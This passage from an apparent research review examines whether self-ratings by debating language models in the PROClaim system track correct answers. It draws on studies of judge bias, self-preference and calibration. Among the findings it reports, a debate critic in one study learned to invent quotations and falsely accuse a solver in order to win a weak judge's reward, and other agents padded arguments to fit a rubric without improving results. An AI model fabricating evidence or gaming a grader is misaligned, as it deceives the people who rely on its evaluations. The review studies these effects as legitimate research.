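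Other features of the study made a relationship harder to find. The ratings varied little, with an average of 0.837 and a standard deviation of 0.023. The 210 runs came from just 35 market scenarios, each used six times, so they contain less information than 210 separate cases would. Huang and colleagues add that the agents used only public information, and that share prices probably already reflected most of it.

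Comparing two runs of the same scenario removes much of the market noise. Across 105 such pairs, the correlation between differences in rating and differences in return was 0.01. Based on the published figures, a rating 0.1 higher went with a return about 0.07 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 points either way. This is better evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a gain of one point per quarter, which many investors would value.

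The result may also be specific to investing. In another trading study, *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026), debate produced a lower Sharpe ratio than the best single specialist. The paper's explanation is that debate helps expose inconsistencies in reasoning about shared evidence, which is a different task from building a portfolio. Judging a factual claim with a recorded answer is much closer to the reasoning task.

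In a separate comparison, Huang and colleagues raised the average rating from 0.72 to 0.84 by giving the agents more detailed instructions, which required numbered claims, cited evidence and explicit causal reasoning. The agents then presented their arguments in the form that the rating rewards. Their mark for evidence rose from 0.51 to 0.85, but their mark for logical validity fell slightly, from 0.87 to 0.82. Returns did not improve either. Over the 35 scenarios, the average quarterly return was 4.16% with the simplest instructions and 4.08% with the most detailed ones.

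## Do ratings of novelty and rebuttal go with correct answers?

No published study seems to have correlated debaters' own ratings of novelty or rebuttal with correct answers. The closest evidence comes from other models' ratings of these qualities and from experiments that add or remove replies. It suggests that rebuttal ratings track correct answers slightly better than novelty ratings do, but there is little evidence for either.

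### What a novelty rating rewards

A debater with a decisive clinical trial will usually cite it in the opening round. The debater then has less to add, so an honest novelty rating will fall even though the case is still as strong. A debater without good evidence may try a different argument every round and truthfully rate each one as new. False statements, such as a citation of an invented study, can also be new to the debate.

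The invented ratings below are for the third round of such a debate. The last column leaves out novelty and keeps the relative weights of logic and rebuttal.

| Debater | Logic | Novelty | Rebuttal | Total | Total without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right side | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.757 |
| Wrong side | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.657 |

The correct side scores 0.10 higher on both logic and rebuttal but 0.11 lower on the total. Novelty has a weight of 0.3, so trailing by 0.60 on novelty takes 0.18 off the correct side's relative total. To offset that, it would have to lead by about 0.26 on both logic and rebuttal.

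In PROClaim, the winning side's total adjusts the confidence in the judges' verdict, but the judges don't compare totals to pick the winner. Suppose the right side had rated its novelty at 0.90 in the opening round, with the same logic and rebuttal ratings. Its total would have been 0.80, which adds 0.18 to the confidence. Its third-round total of 0.59 adds only 0.054, although nothing has weakened its case. PROClaim tries to stop the debate when the arguments start to repeat and uses the ratings from the last round, so honest novelty ratings should usually be low in that round.

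### New material and agreement on a mistake

Rewarding novelty could help because a group that agrees on a mistake may stay wrong until someone raises a point the others haven't considered. But the effect of new material depends on whether it is true. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), models debated whether to believe a supplied passage or their prior knowledge. For one of the five models tested, increasing the debate from one round to five raised accuracy from 61.7% to 99.3% when the passage was correct, but lowered it from 50.3% to 24.7% when the passage was misleading. Longer debates made the model more likely to accept the passage in both cases.

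*Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether novelty and rebuttal ratings go with right answers. Four copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B answered each question, then revised their answers over four more rounds. In plain debate, each copy saw the others' latest answers. A second version also told the copies to evaluate those answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions. In TrueMAD, the researchers' own method, every copy also wrote advice to each of the others before they revised. Two further versions gave each copy a different reasoning strategy, one with the advice and one without.

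Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated the replies from 1 to 10. A high mark for "novel contribution" required a relevant new idea, reasoning step, counterexample or check, and a high mark for "rebuttal precision" required finding a specific error, explaining it and showing its effect. The rubric's instructions were to evaluate the reasoning, not whether the answers agreed.

The table gives, in order, the average novelty rating, the average rebuttal rating and the copies' final accuracy. AIME is a school mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions.

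| Version | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 2.76 / 3.16 / 29.8% | 3.36 / 3.86 / 54.1% | 3.11 / 3.84 / 77.9% |
| Added instruction | 3.13 / 3.41 / 30.4% | 4.36 / 4.53 / 55.3% | 5.17 / 4.99 / 78.0% |
| TrueMAD | 3.12 / 3.82 / 35.4% | 4.23 / 4.86 / 58.0% | 5.12 / 5.42 / 79.3% |
| Different strategies | 2.81 / 2.88 / 30.3% | 3.85 / 4.23 / 56.1% | 4.38 / 5.13 / 77.8% |
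| Different strategies, with advice | 3.08 / 3.51 / 34.6% | 4.18 / 4.68 / 62.3% | 4.80 / 5.24 / 81.5% |

The version with the added instruction had the highest novelty rating on all three tests but was at most 1.1 percentage points more accurate than plain debate. On TruthfulQA, the instruction raised the novelty rating by 2.06 points and accuracy by only 0.08 percentage points. TrueMAD had slightly lower novelty ratings but larger accuracy gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

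Rebuttal ratings matched accuracy better than novelty ratings did. Across the five versions, the rank correlation between rebuttal rating and accuracy is 0.9 on AIME, 0.8 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.6 on TruthfulQA. For novelty, the correlations are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5. But with only five versions, even a correlation of 0.9 isn't statistically significant.

These figures are also averages for whole systems, and Bao and colleagues don't report whether the better-rated replies within a system came from copies that were right more often. Advice from the other copies could have improved accuracy and, separately, raised the rebuttal ratings by giving each copy specific criticisms to answer. The rater may also have recognised real errors more easily when it knew the answer, despite its instructions.

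The experiment supports the idea that debate can break agreement on a mistake. On questions where no more than one of the four copies was right at the start, plain debate reached a final accuracy of 7.6% on AIME, 9.8% on GPQA-Diamond and 6.6% on TruthfulQA. TrueMAD raised these figures to 14.7%, 17.2% and 15.7%. The added instruction produced the highest novelty ratings but raised accuracy less, to 8.1%, 10.9% and 11.4%.

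On TruthfulQA, that instruction also lowered accuracy when at least three copies had started with the right answer, to 96.3% from 97.3% in plain debate. Most questions probably began with a correct majority, so a small loss on these could cancel a larger gain on the rest. New arguments are useful when the group is wrong, but they can also lead it away from a right answer, and a novelty rating doesn't distinguish between these cases.

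Criticism from other copies also worked better than self-criticism. In a control, each copy received three critiques it had written of its own answer. Accuracy was 33.3% on AIME, 54.5% on GPQA-Diamond, and 75.2% on TruthfulQA, the last of which was below the 77.9% for plain debate. A PROClaim self-audit is more like this control than like TrueMAD.

A changed verdict may still be wrong. Ji compared the verdicts of a panel of debating models with those of a reference model. Where the two differed, the panel was right in 54.3% of cases on one test set, 50.2% on another and 29.6% on a third.

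### How much novelty ratings depend on the rater

Models can also differ in how generously they rate. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), models rated scientific ideas, essays and solutions to practical puzzles. The rubric for scientific ideas scores originality separately from feasibility, so an original idea that violates the laws of physics should lose marks only for feasibility.

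For the practical puzzles, three raters largely agreed on which methods were better but gave different marks. For answers that one model had written without debate, Qwen3.5-397B gave an average of 64.6 out of 100, GPT-5.4 gave 30.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 26.9. These marks average unconventional thinking with feasibility and good use of the available items, so they aren't pure novelty ratings. But if PROClaim's two debaters differed in how strictly they rated novelty as much as Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.4 differed here, the stricter debater's total would be about 0.10 lower for an equally novel argument.

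A rating also depends on what the rater can compare the text with. As the number of debate rounds increased from one to five, the average rating for scientific ideas rose from 69.9 to 78.0, but ideas from separate runs became more alike. The effective number of distinct ideas in a set of five fell from 2.54 to 2.38. A model that reads one idea at a time can't detect that other runs have produced something similar. PROClaim's debaters have an easier task because they compare a new argument with an earlier one in the same prompt.

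### Addressing an objection and defeating it

A debater can address an objection by replying to it without defeating it, which requires showing that the objection is false or doesn't matter. Suppose one debater claims that a drug saves lives and the other objects that the trial had only 40 patients. Replying "Small trials are common in this field" addresses the objection but doesn't defeat it. Replying "A later trial with 4,000 patients found the same effect" does defeat it, if that trial exists and was sound.

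PROClaim's self-audit rates how effectively a debater addressed the opponent's latest points, which could mean replying to them or defeating them. Even defeating every objection wouldn't prove a claim, because the opponent may have missed the strongest objection. A debater on the right side may face a fair objection that it can't answer with the available evidence, and an honest rating would then be low.

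Speaking order also affects the rebuttal rating. The debater for the claim speaks first, so it has no opposing argument to answer in the opening round. In the heart-damage debate, it still rated its rebuttal in that round higher than its opponent rated its own, even though the opponent did have an argument to answer. The first speaker's rating may have reflected objections it had anticipated.

The TrueMAD rubric comes closer to measuring whether a rebuttal defeats an objection, since it rewards finding and explaining an error. But a careless rater might still give a high mark to a precise description of an error that the opponent never made.

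### What rebuttals add for a judge

If rebuttals carried much information about who is right, removing them should usually make a judge less accurate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, using problems in logic, mathematics and programming. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, read the solution and chose whether to agree. This critic takes part in the debate, unlike PROClaim's Critic, which only rates it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In full debates, the two copies also exchanged rebuttals before the verdict.

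The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. In the "no critic" column, the proposer explained and defended its solution without opposition.

| Task | Debating model / judge | No critic | Debate without rebuttals | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
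| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

In the Gemini pairing, the critic's first message accounted for 0.130 of the 0.140 improvement over having no critic. Across the eight rows, adding rebuttals changed the score by between −0.050 and +0.019, and the average change was close to zero.

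The critic's first message gives its verdict and its reasons, and judges may have relied mainly on the verdict. With Qwen3.5-35B as judge, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the problems, since problems that mislead a strong critic are probably harder for the judge too.

An earlier paper on the same project, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), describes how the judges used the critics' arguments. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges checked the solution themselves in at least 91% of the correct verdicts reviewed from debates. In the two pairings where it didn't, they did so in 16% to 53% of them and otherwise tended to summarise what the critic said.

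Elasky and colleagues didn't rate individual rebuttals, so these experiments can't show that good rebuttals are unrelated to correctness. The judges could also see the whole problem, and no new evidence arrived during the debate. In PROClaim, a later reply can cite an abstract that neither side had at the start, so rebuttals may matter more there. Still, the results offer little support for giving rebuttal three-quarters as much weight as logic.

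Rebuttals helped in one experiment with a deliberately weakened judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, rewarding it for convincing a weaker Gemini judge. They weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to invent quotations and to claim falsely that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these criticisms. Letting the solver reply kept the judge's verdicts more reliable during training and improved the solver's accuracy. With the standard judge, the reply gave no advantage in preliminary experiments.

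The solver learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against the critic in its replies. These replies might have received low ratings for careful rebuttal, even though having a reply was useful.

The order of the arguments can strongly affect weaker judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges with a prompt meant to induce a belief. Among judges that had mostly started with the right answer, accuracy after the debate was between 86.5% and 94.8% when the correct argument came first, but between 29.3% and 58.6% when it came second. Such judges may give a poor first argument more weight than a good reply to it.

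### Giving way to a wrong rebuttal

A debater might judge its rebuttal by whether it would persuade the opponent. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured how well persuasion tracks correctness. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, then faced a challenge based on another model's answer. Exactly one of the two answers was correct. Each model also judged the two answers side by side.

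The first two columns of figures below show how often the models adopted the other answer. The last column shows what share of the adopted answers would be right if right and wrong challenges were equally common, as they roughly were in the experiment.

| Form of challenge | Adopted when wrong | Adopted when right | Share of adopted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 66% |
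| Part of the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 60% |
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 59% |
| "The answer should be …" | 75.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| Side-by-side comparison | 31.1% | 55.7% | 64% |

Correct challenges always persuaded more often than wrong ones, so a challenge's success is some evidence that it is correct. But adding full reasoning to a bare answer made wrong challenges 2.8 times as successful and correct ones only 2.1 times as successful. Flat assertions with no reasoning were the most persuasive challenges, but their success was the weakest evidence that they were correct.

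Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the reasoning on both sides of 319 disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the challenge scored 0.89 points higher than the original answer when the model accepted the challenge, and 2.58 points lower when the model rejected it. Better-rated rebuttals were therefore more persuasive, but the analysis doesn't show whether they were more often correct.

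Newer models also abandon correct answers, though some do so much less often. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong options. After a model answered a question correctly, the researchers showed it its own argument for a wrong option without saying where the argument came from. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the right answer 17.5% of the time, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. The researchers had turned off the models' reasoning modes, so the rates might be lower in normal use. Telling a model that it had written the argument raised the average rate from 48.7% to 55.7%. PROClaim's debaters are also told that the argument they are rating is their own.

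Results from debates vary just as widely. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 debated questions about cause and effect, disagreements led to corrections far more often than to new mistakes. When copies of the much smaller Qwen3-4B initially disagreed in *SLMJury* (2026), wrong reasoning from the other agents swayed a correct agent 35% to 40% of the time. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), offering a notional reward for correct answers didn't significantly reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases there were more of them.

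PROClaim's debaters can't switch sides during a debate, but a confident wrong attack could still make the debater on the right side rate its own rebuttal lower. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B's endorsement of its earlier position fell by 1.22 points when another agent had to oppose it, compared with 0.50 in ordinary debate. Yet the probability the model gave to its chosen answer fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Nobody has measured whether a self-rating would drop sharply, as the endorsement did, or barely move, as the probability did.

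## Why would a fluent but wrong argument rate itself highly?

A wrong argument can deserve a high logic rating, but a debater may also overrate its own argument. Researchers have proposed several causes. Experiments in which models rated or corrected their own answers support two of these, a preference for their own text and blindness to their own mistakes. The evidence on style, assigned sides and spill-over between criteria comes from ratings of other writers' text. None of the experiments had debaters rate their own logic, novelty or rebuttal.

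### A preference for familiar text

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that leading models could recognise their own writing and tended to favour it. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), which builds on that work, reports that models with better recognition had a stronger preference, and that fine-tuning increased both. Wataoka and colleagues offered a simpler explanation, also in 2024. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) recounts their finding that models gave higher scores to text that was predictable to them, as a model's own text usually is.

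A model that writes the best summary should prefer it, so these results don't show whether the favoured text was better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with known correct answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. On mathematics problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time, and 73% of the time on the exam questions in MMLU.

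A model may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem and so may not recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it, rather than because it favours its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the model's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained. When they reran the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's, by 18 points on one set of articles and 23 on the other.

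Larger models kept more of their self-preference under the control. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong MMLU answers with 62.0% probability, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers, although this result rests on only 50 questions. Self-reflection scores still give wrong answers too much credit, but less of that error is due to self-preference, because another model of similar ability would often overrate the same answers.

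Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, came closer to PROClaim's self-audit by having models apply a list of criteria. Twelve models judged whether programs passed particular tests, which the researchers could check by running the code. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had written it. This ratio was significantly above 1 for eight of the twelve models.

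GPT-5's ratio sounds worse than it probably is. It was the most accurate of the twelve models, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it probably made few mistakes about other models' programs. Dividing by a small error rate gives a large ratio. The remaining bugs in a strong model's code may also be harder to spot. On a set of medical conversations, where no program could check the verdicts, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. That is a bad sign for PROClaim's logic rating, which doesn't cover factual accuracy.

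If both debaters inflated their ratings by the same amount, confidence in the verdict could rise, but the difference between their ratings would stay the same. The ratings would become worse at separating right arguments from wrong ones only if the wrong ones were inflated more.

### Missing the same mistake twice

Wrong arguments could gain more from self-rating because a model that missed a flaw while writing may miss it again while rating. It may lack the knowledge to see the flaw, or have that knowledge but not apply it to its own work.

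Tsui (2025) separated these possibilities in *Self-Correction Bench* by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. A model that corrects the error in the first case but not in the second must have had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

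The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that level, a model that recovered from 60% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only about 21% (0.60 × 0.355) of the same errors in its own replies. The errors included off-by-one answers to trivial questions and faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

Tsui had planted these errors. Mistakes that the models had really made were much harder for them to catch, and they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them when Tsui presented them as coming from the user. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize some of the rest, regardless of where the mistakes appeared. The experiment measured corrections instead of ratings, but a model that misses a flaw has no reason to lower its score for it.

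Reasoning models may do better. Tsui found that data generated by reasoning models contains many examples of a writer stopping to correct a mistake, while ordinary instruction data contains almost none.

Khullar and colleagues had models write fixes for software problems and rate each fix from 0 to 10 for correctness, then used tests to find out which fixes worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 when a fix appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. The AUROC was 0.89 when the model rated a fix in the same reply in which it had written it, and 0.92 when it rated the fix in its next reply. Ratings rose mostly for the fixes that failed, rather than equally for all fixes.

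An AUROC of 0.89 is still far better than anything reported for the stated confidence of debating models. Code may be easier to check than an argument about medical evidence, and these fixes seem to have been easy to tell apart, given the near-perfect result in a new conversation. That result is compatible with Tsui's finding that models caught few of their natural mistakes, because Tsui's models had to reach the right answer, whereas a rating can be useful if it is merely lower for bad work.

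The model rated a fix higher when it appeared as part of the model's own earlier output, but telling the model that it had written the fix did not by itself raise the rating. PROClaim copies the debater's arguments into a separate self-audit prompt. If that prompt starts a new conversation, the audit resembles the condition in which self-ratings worked best, and this particular bias may be small. The bias is more likely to appear if the earlier debate stays in the conversation as the model's own replies.

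### Polish, length and jargon

Style might influence a rating even when the rater has no connection with the text. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used only surface features to predict which of two answers people or models had preferred, and was right 55% to 67% of the time across five public datasets. This doesn't prove that style caused the choices, because better answers may also be better presented.

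*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) describes an experiment that changed style but not content by adding informal wording and other surface noise to text that models had already judged. At a realistic level of noise, a Llama judge changed about 12% of its verdicts when the text contained informal or colloquial fillers, while a GPT model changed about 2%. The departure from edited English caused the changes, whichever fillers the researchers used. These results show that style affects verdicts, but not that polish always raises a rating. Two language models debating each other also tend to write equally clean prose, so this effect may rarely favour one side.

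Length seems to affect models' ratings less than it once did. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a bias towards longer answers of less than 0.011 in all 21 models it covered, across about 541,000 judgments, though with only one rubric. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no bias towards longer answers or towards models of the same family when models graded exam answers using a rubric that contained the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and graders disagreed more. A debater rating itself has no official answer to consult, so the finding of no bias may not apply to it.

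Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied how judges decide when both sides meet the same standard of quality. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read a debate between two models about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. Beforehand, a model checked both sides against a debating rubric, and the researchers regenerated any debate in which either side failed.

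In most of the debates, one side's speeches used a style meant to exploit a bias. Some put favourable information early to anchor the reader, some were longer, some used jargon, and some contained deliberate fallacies such as straw men and false dilemmas. The researchers altered the side accusing the culprit as often as the side accusing the innocent suspect. On average, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

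Typical differences in style probably matter less than this, because Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it swayed at least one of six test models towards the altered side and none away from it. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so the content changed somewhat along with the style.

Speeches with deliberate fallacies passed the quality check, which is the most relevant detail for self-ratings. Speeches that met the standard also did little to help people find the truth. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The debates came from only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap may partly reflect which stories were harder. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the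 time, compared with 46% otherwise. PROClaim's self-audit prompt leaves out the evidence, so a debater can't focus on it when rating itself.

### Arguing for an assigned side

A debater's task is to make the best case for its side, even if it would have answered differently when asked directly. One prompt in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for a model arguing without an opponent, even has the model state how important it is not to concede. A role like this could affect the argument, and also the rating if the model stays in the role while scoring.

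In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. They gave four models 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions, five times each in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model's position was stable. The models then debated one another, taking each side in turn, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four had higher Elo ratings, which are based on wins and losses, when they defended their own position.

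GPT-5-chat then compared arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own position and one against it, without knowing which was which. For all four models, it tended to rate the argument against the model's own position as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence and give more examples, but they won less often than the arguments for the model's own position.

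Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes people more effort and leads to more elaborate stories, but they doubt that the same is true of models. There may be a simpler explanation. Across repeated debates on a question, the judge chose the same side about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. If the judge, Haiku, shared most of the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when defending their own positions, even if they argued no better. An unpopular position may also need more evidence and examples to sound reasonable, which would raise its quality ratings.

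The questions had no recorded answers, so the experiment can't show whether wrong arguments get better ratings than right ones. If the pattern extended to factual claims, a debater assigned to defend a claim it would normally reject could write the better-rated argument and still lose. PROClaim assigns sides regardless of what the models believe, so one debater will often be defending such a claim.

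Carro and colleagues used an outside rater, so they did not test whether an advocate also scores its own case generously. One could test this by having a debater rate its own argument while still in its role, then having the same model rate the same argument in a new conversation, with no side to defend. The difference between the two ratings would combine the effect of the role with the effect that Khullar and colleagues found. Separating the two effects would require a third condition, in which the model has a side but rates an argument that another debater wrote for that side.

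### One impression, three ratings

PROClaim's debaters give all three ratings in one reply. If a debater's overall impression of its case influences every rating, the three ratings provide less information than three independent ratings would. Psychologists call this influence a halo effect and have documented it in human raters for over a century.

An early sign of it in models comes from *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), which includes a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many ratings. One factor, labelled "quality", accounted for most of the variation in the ratings for correctness, completeness and style. The published figures for correctness and style imply a correlation between them of

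0.809 × 0.805 + 0.574 × 0.332 − 0.103 × 0.327 = 0.81

Correct answers may simply be better written, so a high correlation doesn't prove that one rating influenced the other.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested whether the scores a model gives for different skills influence each other. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five skills. After removing what each essay's overall quality and each model's strictness could explain, Sunkavalli found that the five scores still had an average correlation of 0.264. When six of the cheaper models scored each skill in a separate request, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. The essays were the same, so much of the original correlation must have come from giving the scores together. Trained human raters show the effect too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that it is stronger in models.

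The cost to PROClaim's total can be estimated. Suppose that the errors in the three ratings are equally large, with variance σ², and that each pair of errors has correlation r. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the error in the total has variance

σ² × (0.34 + 0.66r)

If the errors are independent, the total's error variance is 0.34σ², which makes it as precise as an average of about 2.9 independent ratings. If the errors correlate at r = 0.31, the total is as precise as 1.8 independent ratings, and at r = 0.16, as precise as 2.2. These correlations come from essay skills, so they are only a rough guide to logic, novelty and rebuttal.

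The main experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) present one criterion at a time to keep ratings from interfering with one another. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how each added criterion creates more ways for this interference to occur. However, Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when models judged one criterion at a time, so separate requests may have a drawback.

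In PROClaim's sample debate, GPT-5-mini's three ratings rose together in the second round, as we would expect if a general impression shaped them all, but DeepSeek-V3.2's novelty and rebuttal ratings moved in opposite directions.

Spill-over between ratings can sometimes help the total track correctness. A debater that assigns its claim a low probability, without saying so, might lower all its ratings, including the one for logic. The total would then contain some information about whether the claim is true, even though the rubric doesn't include correctness. But if the debater's overall impression of its argument comes mainly from polish or from its assigned role, the same error will enter the weighted total through all three ratings.

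### When fluency and correctness go together

The main reply to these worries is that fluent text is often right, because stronger models tend to write better and make fewer mistakes. A rater that favours fluency may therefore usually favour the correct answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that more accurate models preferred their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 on their three tests, and that most of the strong models' preference was justified. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also reports that choosing more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate.

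The reply is strongest when the competing answers come from models of different ability. Qwen2.5-72B's preference for its own mathematics answers was correct 96.6% of the time largely because its answers were usually right. Suppose that it always chose its own answer when that answer was right. To be correct in 96.6% of its choices while also choosing 86% of its wrong answers, it must have had the right answer in about 96% of the pairs. (The figures are averages over seven opponents, so this is approximate.) If it had been right only half the time, with the same tendencies, the share of correct choices would have been

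0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.86) = 54%

PROClaim's debaters swap sides, so each model argues the correct side in only one of its two debates. A model that writes well will write well in both, and a preference for its own style will raise its ratings in both, so neither can be used to tell which debate it is right in.

The calculation may be too pessimistic for a debater with an assigned side. Qwen2.5-72B arrived at its wrong answers itself, whereas a debater defending a false claim may recognize that the claim is false and rate its case lower.

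Fluency could still indicate the right side if true claims are easier to argue for, which is the premise behind using debate to find the truth. The 2024 experiments on persuasive debaters support that premise under favourable conditions, in which the debaters could quote from a story the judge hadn't read. A debater on the right side could find quotations that supported the true answer, while its opponent had to rely on misleading ones. This advantage came at least partly from evidence, so it may be much smaller when arguments are rated for flow and structure.

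## Can self-ratings be made to track correctness?

No published study seems to have tried to make self-ratings of logic, novelty or rebuttal track correctness. Researchers have mostly worked on stated confidence and word probability, by rescaling the scores, training models to report better ones or adding another model's judgment. Most accuracy gains are a few percentage points. Some of these gains probably come from learning which model is more reliable in general, which would help little in a system that assigns each debater a side.

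### Rescaling with a fixed table

An early method needed no labelled answers to fit a curve. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *ReConcile*, had ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 answer a question, state a confidence from 0 to 1 and discuss their answers for up to three rounds. A weighted vote then decided the team's answer. Because the models nearly always reported high confidence, a fixed table spread out the top of the scale:

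| Stated confidence | Voting weight |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 to just under 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 to just under 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.6 and under 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 or lower | 0.1 |

If two models answer "no" with confidences of 0.85 and 0.75, and the third answers "yes" with 1.0, "no" wins by 1.60 to 1.00 on the raw numbers. After rescaling with the table, "yes" wins by 1.0 to 0.8, so one very confident model can outvote two less confident ones.

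On 100 questions from StrategyQA, the weighted vote was right 79.0% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a plain majority vote. Taking the most confident model's answer did worse than either, at 74.7%. Rescaling the confidence scores added little, since weighting by raw confidence scored 78%. Chen and colleagues also seem to have picked the rescaling table by comparing several on the same questions, which would inflate the result for the one they chose.

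The table merges nearby values but never puts a lower confidence above a higher one. Like Platt scaling, it can therefore change a model's calibration but can't improve discrimination among that model's answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, the small model Ministral's reported confidence averaged 98.1 after it debated difficult arithmetic problems, but only 14.4% of its answers were right. An increasing curve could lower that average to 14.4 but wouldn't make it easier to tell which answers were right.

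Among the GPT-5.5 copies that Ji tested, some moderately confident answers were right more often than the most confident ones. Adjusting the scores with an increasing curve would keep them in this wrong order. Histogram binning can reverse the order, but it requires labelled answers and can go wrong when two models compete.

### How binning can make the right debater look unsure

Suppose model A has answered 100 test questions. It was right on 56 of the 80 where it reported at least 90% confidence, and on 9 of the 20 where it reported less. Histogram binning replaces any new confidence of 90% or more with 56/80 = 0.70, and any lower one with 9/20 = 0.45. Model B did better, getting 85% of its high-confidence answers right.

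The two models now disagree, with A reporting 97% confidence and B reporting 92%. Rescaling changes these scores to 0.70 and 0.85, so B now ranks higher. This is usually an improvement, because B has been right more often when highly confident. But when A is right and B is wrong, binning gives the correct model the lower score. Whenever both models are in their top bins, B scores higher regardless of the question, so the comparison reflects only their past records.

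Something similar seems to have happened in ConfMAD, Lin and Hooi's debate system. The table below covers debates between GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4, using the probability of the words in each model's final answer. Temperature scaling, one of the methods, divides the model's internal scores for possible next words by a constant before turning them into probabilities. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The win rates are for the correct side.

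| Test and rescaling | Opening win rate | Win rate after one exchange | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
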